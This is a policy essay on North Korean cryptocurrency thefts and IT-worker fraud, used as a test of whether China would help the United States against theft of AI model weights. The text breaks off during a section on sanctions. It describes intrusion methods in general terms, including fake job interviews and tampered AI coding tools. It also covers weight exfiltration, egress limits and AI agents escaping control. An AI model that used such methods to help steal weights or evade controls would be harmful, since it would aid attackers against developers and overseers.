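# North Korean state hackers as a test of US–China cooperation against AI theft

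## North Korea's hackers, its hidden IT workers and what they have stolen

North Korea is a one-party state of about 26 million people. It has been under United Nations sanctions since 2006, when it first tested a nuclear weapon, and those sanctions now bar most of its exports. The government makes up part of the lost income through hacking and remote IT work. State hackers break into companies abroad, especially the exchanges where people trade and store cryptocurrency. Other North Koreans with technical training use false names to hold remote jobs at foreign technology firms, and they send most of their pay to the state.

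Since May 2026, officials in Washington and Beijing have said they want to keep the most powerful AI models away from "non-state actors". That term does not cover North Korea, which is a state and a partner of both China and Russia. Whether China or Russia would act if North Korea stole such a model matters only if North Korea could plausibly steal one. Evidence on that question comes from what it has already stolen.

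### The units and whom they answer to

The Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence service, runs most of the hacking. It belongs to the armed forces and, by most outside accounts, answers to the leader, Kim Jong Un. When the US Treasury sanctioned the hackers in September 2019, it said that the North Korean government had created the best-known group, the Lazarus Group, and that the bureau controlled it.

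All these names come from outsiders, so they overlap. "Lazarus Group" is a collective label that governments and security firms use for the North Korean state's hacking units. It became widely known after the 2014 breach of Sony Pictures, which had made a comedy about Kim (NDTV Profit, 2026). "APT38" is a narrower label for the military hackers who go after money, and who stole part of the Bangladeshi central bank's reserves in 2016. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean operations for the security firm DTEX, says Pyongyang split APT38 into several arms after that success, including TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*).

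TraderTraitor is the FBI's term for a pattern of activity against cryptocurrency firms. IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) points out that the FBI has used the name for two huge thefts, but that this does not establish that the same people carried out both. Some journalists treat TraderTraitor as part of Lazarus, and others treat it as a separate group. Every account links the activity to North Korea, so these differences hardly matter for deciding which government is responsible.

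Other units steal information. Rzeczpospolita's *Północnokoreańscy hakerzy budują zaplecze AI. Wykorzystują lokalne modele językowe* notes that the US Treasury sanctioned Kimsuky in 2023 as a government group that gathers intelligence for Pyongyang's strategic aims. Andariel, another arm of the bureau, targets military and engineering designs. American, British and South Korean agencies described its break-ins at defence, aerospace and nuclear organisations in a joint advisory in July 2024. An AI model would be an ordinary target for units like these, though an odd one for a unit whose job is to bring in cash.

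North Korea reportedly selects pupils with an early talent for mathematics and science, trains them in cyberwarfare for three to five years and sends the best to elite universities (The Korea Times, *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, 2026).

### Bybit, February 2025

Cryptocurrency is recorded on a shared public ledger called a blockchain. Anyone who can authorise transactions from a wallet can move the funds in it, so a thief needs to reach the people or machines that authorise them.

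The attackers reached Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, through Safe, the outside supplier of its wallet software. On 4 February 2025, one of Safe's developers added files from a contaminated software project, which gave the attackers access to the developer's laptop, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. They stole the developer's credentials and used them to reach Bybit's funds, according to the FBI's account in Fortune (2026). On 21 February, they emptied a wallet holding about $1.5 billion.

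The FBI (2025) publicly blamed North Korea within a week, named the activity TraderTraitor and asked exchanges and other services to block the thieves' addresses. By then the thieves had spread part of the money over thousands of addresses. Little of it came back, and in April 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that less than 4 per cent was frozen. Published figures for the loss range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion, probably more because of rounding and changes in the coins' price than because of any dispute about what was stolen.

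### Binance, October 2026

Twenty months later, hackers used the same approach with more patience and stole four times as much from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The fullest account of the theft is Binance's initial incident report of 3 November, which The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and Cybernews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 billion attack* (2026) summarise.

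The campaign began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded tampered software. Binance noticed, replaced his machine and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were. In September they targeted a second employee, who was looking for a new job. They put him through a fake recruitment process, including a video meeting with the supposed head of a nonexistent company, and he downloaded a coding assignment that infected his work computer. On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more engineers' machines. One of those engineers had permission to deploy software close to the wallets, and the attackers used that permission nine days later.

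Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, across ten blockchains, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) by the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, because suspending customers' withdrawals did not by itself shut the attackers out. Binance also says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts during 2026. All of this comes from the victim, which has already revised its account once, having first blamed a single laptop and then found further points of entry.

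The FBI's figure of "more than $6 billion", Binance's $6.3 billion and TRM Labs' $6.36 billion are compatible. TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026) gives a higher figure, $6.7 billion, which no later account supports.

The figures for what happened to the money afterwards are easy to mix up, because they measure different things:

- **Frozen.** Some coins have an issuer or a governing body that can block them at a given address. Tether, Circle, Ripple and others did so, as Protos' *US seizes $1.2 billion frozen after North Korean Binance hack* lists. Binance first spoke of about $3 billion and then of $2.85 billion "frozen or intercepted"; the Justice Department and TRM Labs give about $2.7 billion.
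- **Under court authority.** On 12 November the Justice Department announced that it had court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. That sum is part of the $2.7 billion and does not come on top of it, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026).
- **Replaced.** Binance set aside $6.34 billion of its own money and by 12 November said that it had covered every affected asset, as The Block's *DOJ moves to seize $1.2 billion from Binance hack* (2026) reports. Customers were whole again, but the thieves lost nothing by it.

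According to TRM Labs' figures of 30 October, the attackers still held $2.4 billion in coins that have no issuer and that nobody can freeze. The response was the fastest in the industry's history, but it still left North Korea or the launderers it sells to with billions of dollars to use.

### The accusation, the president's doubt and the denial

The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft on Saturday 31 October, two days after it happened. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Secret Service joined in the attribution that weekend and that the FBI published a list of the addresses that held the stolen coins. Private blockchain analysts had already reached the same conclusion. Their agreement is some evidence for the attribution, since anyone can trace the coins on the public ledgers. But the FBI named no individuals, and outsiders cannot check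 any other intelligence it may have.

On the same Saturday, President Trump declined to endorse the finding. "We don't know if it's North Korea," he said, adding that if it was, "we'll talk to them about it". He was trying to revive diplomacy with Kim Jong Un at the time, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. On 12 November his own Justice Department attributed the theft to North Korean military hackers, but governments that don't want to accept the FBI's finding can still quote Trump's remark.

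Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, responded for North Korea on 3 November. She called the accusation a "grave political provocation" and said that the United States blindly ties her country to cybercrime wherever it happens. North Korea has denied most of the major attacks attributed to it, including the Sony breach and the WannaCry malware of 2017. This denial was new in coming from someone of her rank. She rarely comments on hacking cases, according to The Korea Times' *US reiterates concerns over N. Korean cybercrime*. She offered no evidence against the FBI's finding, and a State Department spokesperson replied the same day that cryptocurrency theft had become a significant source of funding for North Korea's weapons programmes.

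### How much in all

Chainalysis and TRM Labs publish the most widely quoted totals. Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* (2026) combines Chainalysis's annual figures for earlier years with TRM Labs' figure for 2026.

| Year | Estimated theft | Whose count |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $29 million | Chainalysis |
| 2018 | $522 million | Chainalysis |
| 2019–2021 | a few hundred million dollars a year | Chainalysis |
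| 2022 | $1.65 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2023 | $661 million | Chainalysis |
| 2024 | $1.3 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2025 | $2.0 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

Chainalysis counts more than $13 billion stolen from 2021 to 2026, and TRM Labs counts $12.8 billion over a longer period, from 2017. The two firms agree fairly well on 2026, when the Binance theft accounts for most of the total, so the gap must come from earlier years. Without 2026, TRM Labs has about $5.4 billion for nine years, while Chainalysis has about $5.6 billion for 2022 to 2025 alone. Nobody claims responsibility for these thefts, so each firm decides for itself how much evidence it needs before attributing one to North Korea. Each also converts coins into dollars in its own way.

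Estimates of the number of North Korean thefts differ far more than estimates of the amount stolen. TRM Labs attributes 100 thefts to North Korea since 2017, whereas the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026) attributes 79 in 2025 alone. Yet the report's total for 2025, $2.06 billion, almost matches that of Chainalysis, so the disagreement is evidently about small thefts. Five thefts (Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin) make up $9.1 billion of TRM Labs' $12.8 billion, and without Binance the 2026 total would be about $1 billion, half that of 2025. The yearly totals therefore reflect many attempts and an occasional very large theft rather than steady growth.

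Government estimates are lower than private ones. South Korea's spy agency estimated in December 2022 that the North had stolen about $1.1 billion over five years, which is less than Chainalysis gives for 2022 alone. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven states that monitors the sanctions on North Korea, took over this work in 2024 after a Russian veto ended the UN panel that had done it. In its October 2025 report, the team counted at least $1.19 billion stolen in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Those figures are slightly below the private estimates but broadly agree with them.

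### The workers with borrowed names

The hidden IT workers are a separate workforce from the hackers. According to a US advisory of May 2022, most of them work under bodies involved in North Korea's weapons programmes, and the state may keep up to 90 per cent of what they earn. The scheme has become fairly standardised, and US court cases have revealed each step.

The worker first uses the stolen or borrowed papers of a real person, often an American, or poses as a national of another Asian country. He then applies for remote jobs, usually in software, and passes a video interview, lately with help from AI tools. The new employer sends a work laptop to what it believes is his home. The address belongs to a paid helper, who plugs the laptop in and installs software that lets the worker operate it from abroad, so the company sees an ordinary domestic connection. Investigators call a house full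 of these laptops a "laptop farm". The wages go to accounts that the helper or the worker controls, and from there to the state.

One helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Her laptop farm served workers who had used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies, and prosecutors put the revenue at more than $17 million. An indictment in December 2024 charged 14 North Koreans who, prosecutors said, had brought in at least $88 million over about six years through two companies that told their staff to earn at least $10,000 a month each. The American helpers are the only part of the scheme within reach of an American court, and the US Justice Department targets them in their own right under its Domestic Enabler Initiative.

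In 2024, the former UN Panel of Experts passed on an estimate that North Korea's hidden IT workers together earn $250 million to $600 million a year. That is much less than the hackers steal in a good year, but the IT workers bring in money every month.

Most of these workers seem to do the job and draw the salary, and some are good at it, but a minority also extort their employers or help state hackers. The FBI warned in January 2025 that workers whose employers had found them out were copying company code to personal accounts and demanding money not to release it. According to Fortune (2025), North Koreans inside cryptocurrency companies used their positions to gain privileged information and cause large breaches. Modern Consensus describes agents under false identities who worked as trusted insiders at decentralised-finance projects while passing intelligence to state hacking units. It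 is unclear how often this happens, because a breach with inside help can look like any other breach from outside.

### Why this matters to an AI developer

Current AI models are stored as very large files of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months, at a cost that can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, until the model can write, program or reason. Anyone who then copies the file can run the model without its developer, given enough suitable computers. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The companies behind most frontier models, the most capable at a given time, keep the weights secret and let customers send requests to the company's own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut people off, but it can't do this with a stolen copy.

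The weights of a frontier model are kept on guarded servers, as the keys to Binance's wallets were. But people have to reach those servers to train, test and deploy the model, and their machines and credentials are a way in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur et al., 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, lists 38 distinct ways an attacker might get at weights, including the abuse of an employee's legitimate access. The Binance attackers needed just one engineer with the right permission and were willing to spend four months finding him. A hired impostor might skip most of that work, since the company issues the laptop and the password.

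One advantage for the defender is that model weights are bulky, whereas a cryptocurrency theft moves only a few short messages. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second. A developer that limits how much data may leave its servers can make the transfer far slower and more likely to raise an alarm. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced controls of this sort in May 2025. Still, Binance's attackers kept some of their access for nearly four hours after the first alert.

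A stolen file is harder to contain than stolen cryptocurrency. Stolen coins stay visible on a public ledger and issuers can freeze some of them, as they did with more than 40 per cent of the Binance money. A copied file has no issuer to freeze it and no ledger to trace it, and the thief can copy it again for free. The victim also cannot make up the loss from a reserve fund, because it has lost exclusive possession of the file.

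North Korean hackers already target the kind of people who build AI systems. The Justice Department says that a campaign it calls FaceStealer used faked video meetings to steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months, and that the hackers also pursued the volunteers and engineers who maintain open-source software. Analysts have blamed North Korean hackers for tampering with axios, a widely used software component, in March 2026. Someone who controls such a component may gain access to every company that installs it, including AI developers. Rzeczpospolita, citing the news agency Yonhap, reports that an employee of an American security firm got into North Korean hackers' servers and found traces of attacks through fake job tests on more than 1,600 companies in 57 countries.

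At least one documented case involves a company that works on AI. In June 2025, federal prosecutors in Massachusetts said that someone in an IT-worker scheme had remotely opened files on a Californian defence contractor's laptop between January and April 2024. The contractor develops AI-powered equipment, and the files included technical data under US arms-export controls. Prosecutors did not mention model weights, and the contractor did not develop frontier models.

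As of mid-November 2026, there was no known public accusation that North Korea had stolen, or tried to steal, an AI model's weights. It is reasonable to infer from the cryptocurrency thefts and the hired impostors that it could, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how well their defences would hold against the same methods. The lack of a known case is less reassuring than it would be for a cryptocurrency exchange, because a developer still has its weights after they are copied and may not notice the theft. Binance found out within minutes because its money was gone.

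## The view that rival powers share an interest in keeping AI from rogue actors

A developer whose model weights were stolen would need governments to find the copy, cut off the computers running it and arrest any thieves within reach. If North Korea were the thief, much would depend on China, which accounts for nearly all of North Korea's foreign trade and provides one of its few internet connections. Some American officials and researchers think China would have its own reasons to help, even while competing with the United States in AI.

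On 14 May 2026, while President Trump was meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the US and China would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026).

### The argument step by step

Bessent gave the conclusion and little of the reasoning. Written out, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

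1. A stolen frontier model could seriously harm every major power, whichever country built it.
2. Neither the United States nor China gains when a third party holds such a model.
3. Each of them can police people and places that the other cannot reach.
4. So each has a reason to help the other keep models out of third parties' hands, even while they compete.

In May, it was easy to believe that a stolen AI model could hurt everyone, because Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed serious security flaws in widely used software and banks were hurrying to repair their systems. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt the financial system, according to AsiaOne. Much of the world runs the same operating systems and browsers, so a model that finds a flaw in an American bank's software may well have found one in a Chinese bank's too.

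Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, makes the fullest case for a common danger in a late-2025 essay in Mint. He writes that terrorists with advanced AI could threaten both the United States and China, and lists cyberattacks that paralyse infrastructure, new biological weapons, disinformation campaigns and armed drones. He argues that intense competition is a reason for diplomacy, citing the arms-control agreements that Washington and Moscow made at the height of the Cold War.

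The claim that neither power gains from a third party's theft draws on the history of weapons nonproliferation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, compares advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which rival powers have worked to keep from spreading. A state can deter another state by threatening to retaliate, but this works badly against a small group with no territory to lose. The paper recommends that governments track advanced AI chips, guard model weights and make developers build in safeguards against misuse. Its case for nonproliferation requires only that rivals fear the same outsiders, and it still expects states to deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

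That history also shows that rivals have found it easier to agree on terrorists than on each other's allies. The claim is therefore weakest in cases like North Korea, which is an ally of China rather than a "non-state actor".

The division of police work is the least controversial part. The United States has jurisdiction over the companies that build most closed frontier models, the designers of the best chips and payments in dollars. China controls its own territory, networks and banks. The two already help each other in some criminal matters. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump in November that their work on narcotics, illegal migration and online fraud had brought "positive results". Trump credits the work on narcotics with a 97 per cent fall in the fentanyl entering the United States by sea. In Global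 Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, cites fentanyl as proof that the two can cooperate where their interests overlap.

Fentanyl, however, is an odd example of a shared interest. The people it kills are overwhelmingly in North America, and China acted under pressure from American tariffs, one of which Washington halved in November 2025 in return for Chinese promises on the drug. The case suggests that China will sometimes police a problem that barely affects it if the incentives are strong enough. A similar bargain over stolen weights is possible, but it would last only as long as Washington kept providing those incentives.

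### A precedent, and the unofficial talks

Sullivan's example of successful cooperation comes from November 2024, when Biden and Xi declared that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly anyone disputes the principle. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and Beijing agreed to the statement even though, according to Sullivan, it knew that a bilateral text would put some distance between itself and Moscow.

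This is the essay's best evidence that China will sometimes accept an AI-safety commitment that a partner dislikes. But the commitment required nothing of Russia and very little of China. Acting on a North Korean theft could require China to arrest a partner's agents or cut off their connections, a much bigger step than signing a statement. Sullivan also concedes that verification is harder for AI than for missiles, which governments can count. Washington would have trouble telling a serious Chinese investigation from a token one.

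The view also has support outside government. R. David Edelman, an American, has spent seven years in a "track II" dialogue on AI and national security, in which scholars, former officials and business people meet without speaking for their governments. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he discusses both countries' worries about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. Chinese scientists have expressed similar worries. In March 2024, a group that included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI. These included that no system should carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.

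Those red lines concern what AI systems may do, regardless of who controls them. They are some evidence that informed people in both countries fear the same harms, but they leave open what China should do about AI theft by neighboring North Korea. The participants also cannot commit Beijing to anything.

### What the two governments announced in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and each meeting produced some statement about AI. The American and Chinese accounts only partly overlap.

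The protocol from the May talks in Beijing is known from Bessent's interview. Neither Avcioglu nor AsiaOne quotes a Chinese official on AI, though Avcioglu relays Xi's warning about Taiwan from the Chinese statement on the talks. Bessent's phrase "get a hold of these models" could cover the theft of weights. AsiaOne paraphrases the aim as stopping bad actors from "exploiting" the models, and a developer could do that just by screening its customers. Bessent also said that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and that Washington would put "US best practices, US values" into the rules and spread them to the rest of the world. Beijing is unlikely to describe a joint protocol that way.

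On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and that he wanted a shared vision of "common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

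Xi then made a state visit to Washington. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and said they would take place by November. The Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but continued to use "artificial intelligence".

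Under the American text, the channel should also help to calm serious incidents, but the text gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). Bessent came closest to his theme of May with his own suggestions for later discussions, which he said could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

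Both governments qualified the agreement within days. Trump told reporters the United States was well ahead and "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said China was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports.

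In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and misunderstandings, and warned that "our interests will not always coincide" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that technical-level conversations had taken place and that he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

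Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Bessent gave a narrower and firmer account the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Xinhua's report of the meeting includes neither the military pledge nor the guardrails. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the military pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

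UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said the two sides had set the November round of the dialogue for the 27th and were still settling the agenda and the participants. It is unclear whether the round took place, since as of 28 November there was no known public account of a session on that date. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, thinks delay suits Beijing and that its goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking" (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026)). A more charitable reading is that the two governments had only just begun. Either way, the year produced a dialogue, a channel with no published rules and a pledge about military AI. The protocol against non-state actors, which Bessent had announced first, is not known to exist in writing.

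### What the texts leave out

None of the AI commitments reported from the three meetings mentions stolen weights, North Korea or any other third country. The two governments do name third countries when they want to, so diplomatic habit doesn't fully explain the omission. In September both said Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons, CBS News reports. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen deals with nuclear risks.

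The incident channel might still be useful after a theft, since nobody has defined an incident. But the experts who spoke to VOA had events other than theft in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that the trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A stolen model fits none of these descriptions until somebody uses it to do damage, and by then there may be many copies.

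Before one government could warn the other about a theft, the developer would also have to notice the loss and report it to its own government. Triolo points out that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Washington would then have to tell Beijing that an American laboratory had lost its best model, and probably say something about what the model could do. A president who does not want to "open it up" might prefer to say nothing. He might also worry, with some reason, that Chinese intelligence would start looking for the stolen model for itself.

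### Who would lose more

The argument for cooperation often fails to distinguish between two kinds of loss from the theft of an AI model. The developer's country no longer has a model that its rivals lack, and the thief does damage with it.

The United States would bear most of the loss of exclusive possession. Trump claims a lead over China of "at least a year". He has every reason to exaggerate, but Bessent also describes the United States as ahead. Many of China's leading models, including those of DeepSeek and several from Alibaba, are open-weight, so there are no secret weights to steal. ByteDance and Alibaba keep some of their strongest models closed, so China also has secrets to protect, but it has fewer weights to lose than the United States and they are probably less valuable.

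China might even benefit from the theft of an American model. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to large numbers of questions. In April 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives said that DeepSeek had very likely done this, and in February 2026 Anthropic made the same accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Beijing rejects such charges. Distillation differs from theft because it produces an imitation without taking the original model's weights. But a developer willing to copy a model this way would presumably also want the weights, and a North Korean thief might offer to sell them.

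Chinese analysts also see the imbalance. Cui reads American policy as an attempt to manage risks jointly while keeping the US technological advantage. If he is right, helping to guard American model weights would preserve the American lead, and Washington has given China little reason to do that without getting something in return. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times (2026).

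Open-weight models create a further difficulty, because the two governments disagree about what counts as spreading a dangerous capability. Bessent said in November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reports. Washington might reasonably take a promise to keep powerful models away from rogue actors to include limits on what Chinese companies publish, but China presents its open models as a benefit to poorer countries. Publishing open models also limits the value of a theft. If they trail the frontier by a year, a stolen frontier model gives the thief about a year's advantage over anyone who waits.

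Defenders of the shared-interest view can fairly reply that a stolen model can harm countries other than the one that built it. Chinese banks, power grids and hospitals depend on software, and a thief could attack them with an American model as easily as with a Chinese one. They may even be easier targets than their American counterparts. According to AsiaOne, the US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to repair weaknesses that Anthropic's Mythos model had revealed. Anthropic does not sell to companies under Chinese control, so Chinese banks could not openly use Mythos to search their own systems. They benefit when someone repairs widely used software, but they have to find flaws in their own programs with weaker tools.

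With this reply, much of the argument still holds. Cooperation can make sense for China even if a theft would hurt it less than America, as long as the harm outweighs what China would give up by cooperating, including anything it would lose by letting its rival keep its lead. China would probably benefit from helping to keep AI from a terrorist group that might strike Shanghai as readily as New York. The benefit is much less certain with North Korea, which depends on Chinese trade and has a strong reason to leave Chinese banks alone. In that case, Beijing would be weighing a definite sacrifice against the chance that Pyongyang misjudges an attack or sells the stolen file to someone with less to lose.

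## Three reasons offered for not relying on China's help

Many specialists doubt that Beijing would make that sacrifice, for different reasons. Scholars of China's alliance with North Korea often expect it to protect its neighbour. People who have worked on sanctions think China will help if the penalties for refusing are heavy enough. Security researchers want AI developers to build defences that would hold without any foreign government's help.

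### China protects its ally

Xi Jinping made his first foreign trip of 2026 to Pyongyang on 8 and 9 June. He had hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Beijing in May. The Straits Times' *Xi leaves North Korea with renewed signs of China’s influence* reports that Zhang Guangxin, who teaches at Zhejiang Gongshang University, sees the visit as a declaration that North Korea is still China's most important neighbour.

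The usual explanation for China's protection of North Korea is that the country lies between the Chinese border and the American troops in South Korea. Lee Seong-hyon, of the George H.W. Bush Foundation for US-China Relations, told The Straits Times that a nuclear-armed North Korea also works as a "lightning rod" for China, because the United States, Japan and South Korea have to guard against it and so have less to spare for Taiwan and the South China Sea. In Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi lands in North Korea for rare visit* (2026), he says Beijing is therefore moving towards "underwriting regime durability" instead of pressing the North to disarm. If he is right, North Korea is useful to China partly because it causes trouble for America, and it would cause more with a stolen American model.

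China's attitude to North Korea's nuclear weapons fits this explanation. In late 2025 a Chinese white paper on defence and arms control omitted the phrase "denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula" for the first time in nearly two decades. After the May 2026 summit, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea, but the Chinese account left this out, much as later Chinese accounts left out American claims about AI. Zhao Tong, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks Beijing now considers real progress on disarmament unrealistic and gives it low priority while managing its competition with Washington.

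One reason offered is that China has come to tolerate North Korea's nuclear weapons, so it would presumably tolerate a stolen AI model there too. However, China opposed the weapons for years and gave up only after it had failed to stop them. In the first days after model weights are stolen, it might still be possible to stop the thieves from making more copies.

China might also hope for a share of what North Korea steals. Xi proposed closer cooperation in science and technology, law enforcement and military affairs during the June visit, according to The Korea Herald's *Kim, Xi vow stronger North Korea-China ties, silent on denuclearization*. There is no known public evidence that Pyongyang has passed stolen AI technology to China, and Pyongyang might well prefer to keep a powerful model to itself or charge for it.

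China and North Korea may also be less close than their ceremonies suggest. In July, they exchanged senior delegations for the 65th anniversary of their defence treaty. Yet Rachel Minyoung Lee (2026), in *North Korea's Subdued Signaling Toward China During Treaty Anniversary*, points out that North Korea's statements about China were restrained. Just before the North Korean premier left for Beijing, state media carried two items on the country's nuclear forces that she thinks were partly aimed at China. Town, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Visit to Pyongyang*, likewise see no deep rapport between Xi and Kim, and note that the two sides described the results of their summit differently.

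This distance may not make China more willing to punish North Korea. Yang Moo-jin, of the University of North Korean Studies in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that China wants to keep the North from depending too much on Moscow. Arresting North Korean hackers at America's request could push Kim further towards Russia, which has needed his soldiers in Ukraine. Cho Han-bum, of the Korea Institute for National Unification, expects North Korea to matter less to Russia once that war ends. China could then press Kim with less risk of pushing him towards Russia.

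### What the 1961 treaty requires

Hardly any of the defence treaty between China and North Korea applies to theft. The treaty is China's only formal military alliance, and people often cite it as a reason why China would stand by North Korea. Three of its seven articles matter here (*Treaty of Friendship, Co-operation and Mutual Assistance*, 1961, English text in "The World and Japan" Database).

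Article II obliges each country to give the other "military and other assistance by all means at its disposal" if an armed attack puts it in a state of war. Stealing a file from an American company does not trigger that duty, and neither would American sanctions or arrests in response. An American air strike on the hackers' headquarters might. But the treaty doesn't oblige China to support the North if the North attacks the United States first, as the historian Jian Chen notes in *Is Beijing Bound to Defend North Korea during War?*, so Beijing could easily argue about who had started the conflict.

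Article III is more of a problem, because it forbids either country to take part in "any action or measure directed against the other". North Korea could say that a joint Chinese and American operation against its hackers broke this promise. But China endorsed United Nations sanctions on North Korea in 2006, while Article III was in force, and the treaty survived. Beijing could use the article as an excuse for refusing to help, but it probably wouldn't stop a Chinese government that wanted to help.

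In Article V, China and North Korea promise each other scientific and technical cooperation and agree not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. North Koreans who hack from Chinese territory are subject to Chinese law, so arresting them would hardly be interference.

The treaty's text sets no renewal date and keeps it in force until both sides agree to change or end it, although some accounts describe it as renewing every 20 years. China therefore has no approaching deadline to use as quiet pressure. Chen says the Soviet treaty with North Korea, signed days earlier and almost identical, had a ten-year term.

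China's conduct during the Cold War depended more on its interests than on the treaty's wording. It was willing to defend North Korea in words after a provocation, but not to be drawn into a war. In January 1968 North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, a US Navy spy ship carrying code machines, so the seizure was also a theft of American secrets. China's relations with North Korea were poor at the time, but it still declared "firm support" and warned Washington against an attack. In April 1975 Kim Il Sung went to Beijing to seek backing for a war to unify Korea. Mao Zedong showed no interest, and Deng Xiaoping in effect vetoed the plan.

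### China acts for a price

Others believe that China will act against North Korea when its banks, its reputation or its dealings with Washington are at risk. They would rely mainly on secondary sanctions, penalties on third parties that deal with a sanctioned state. Banks around the world settle dollar payments through accounts at American banks. A Chinese bank that lost those accounts would lose much of its foreign business, which is worth far more than its North Korean customers.

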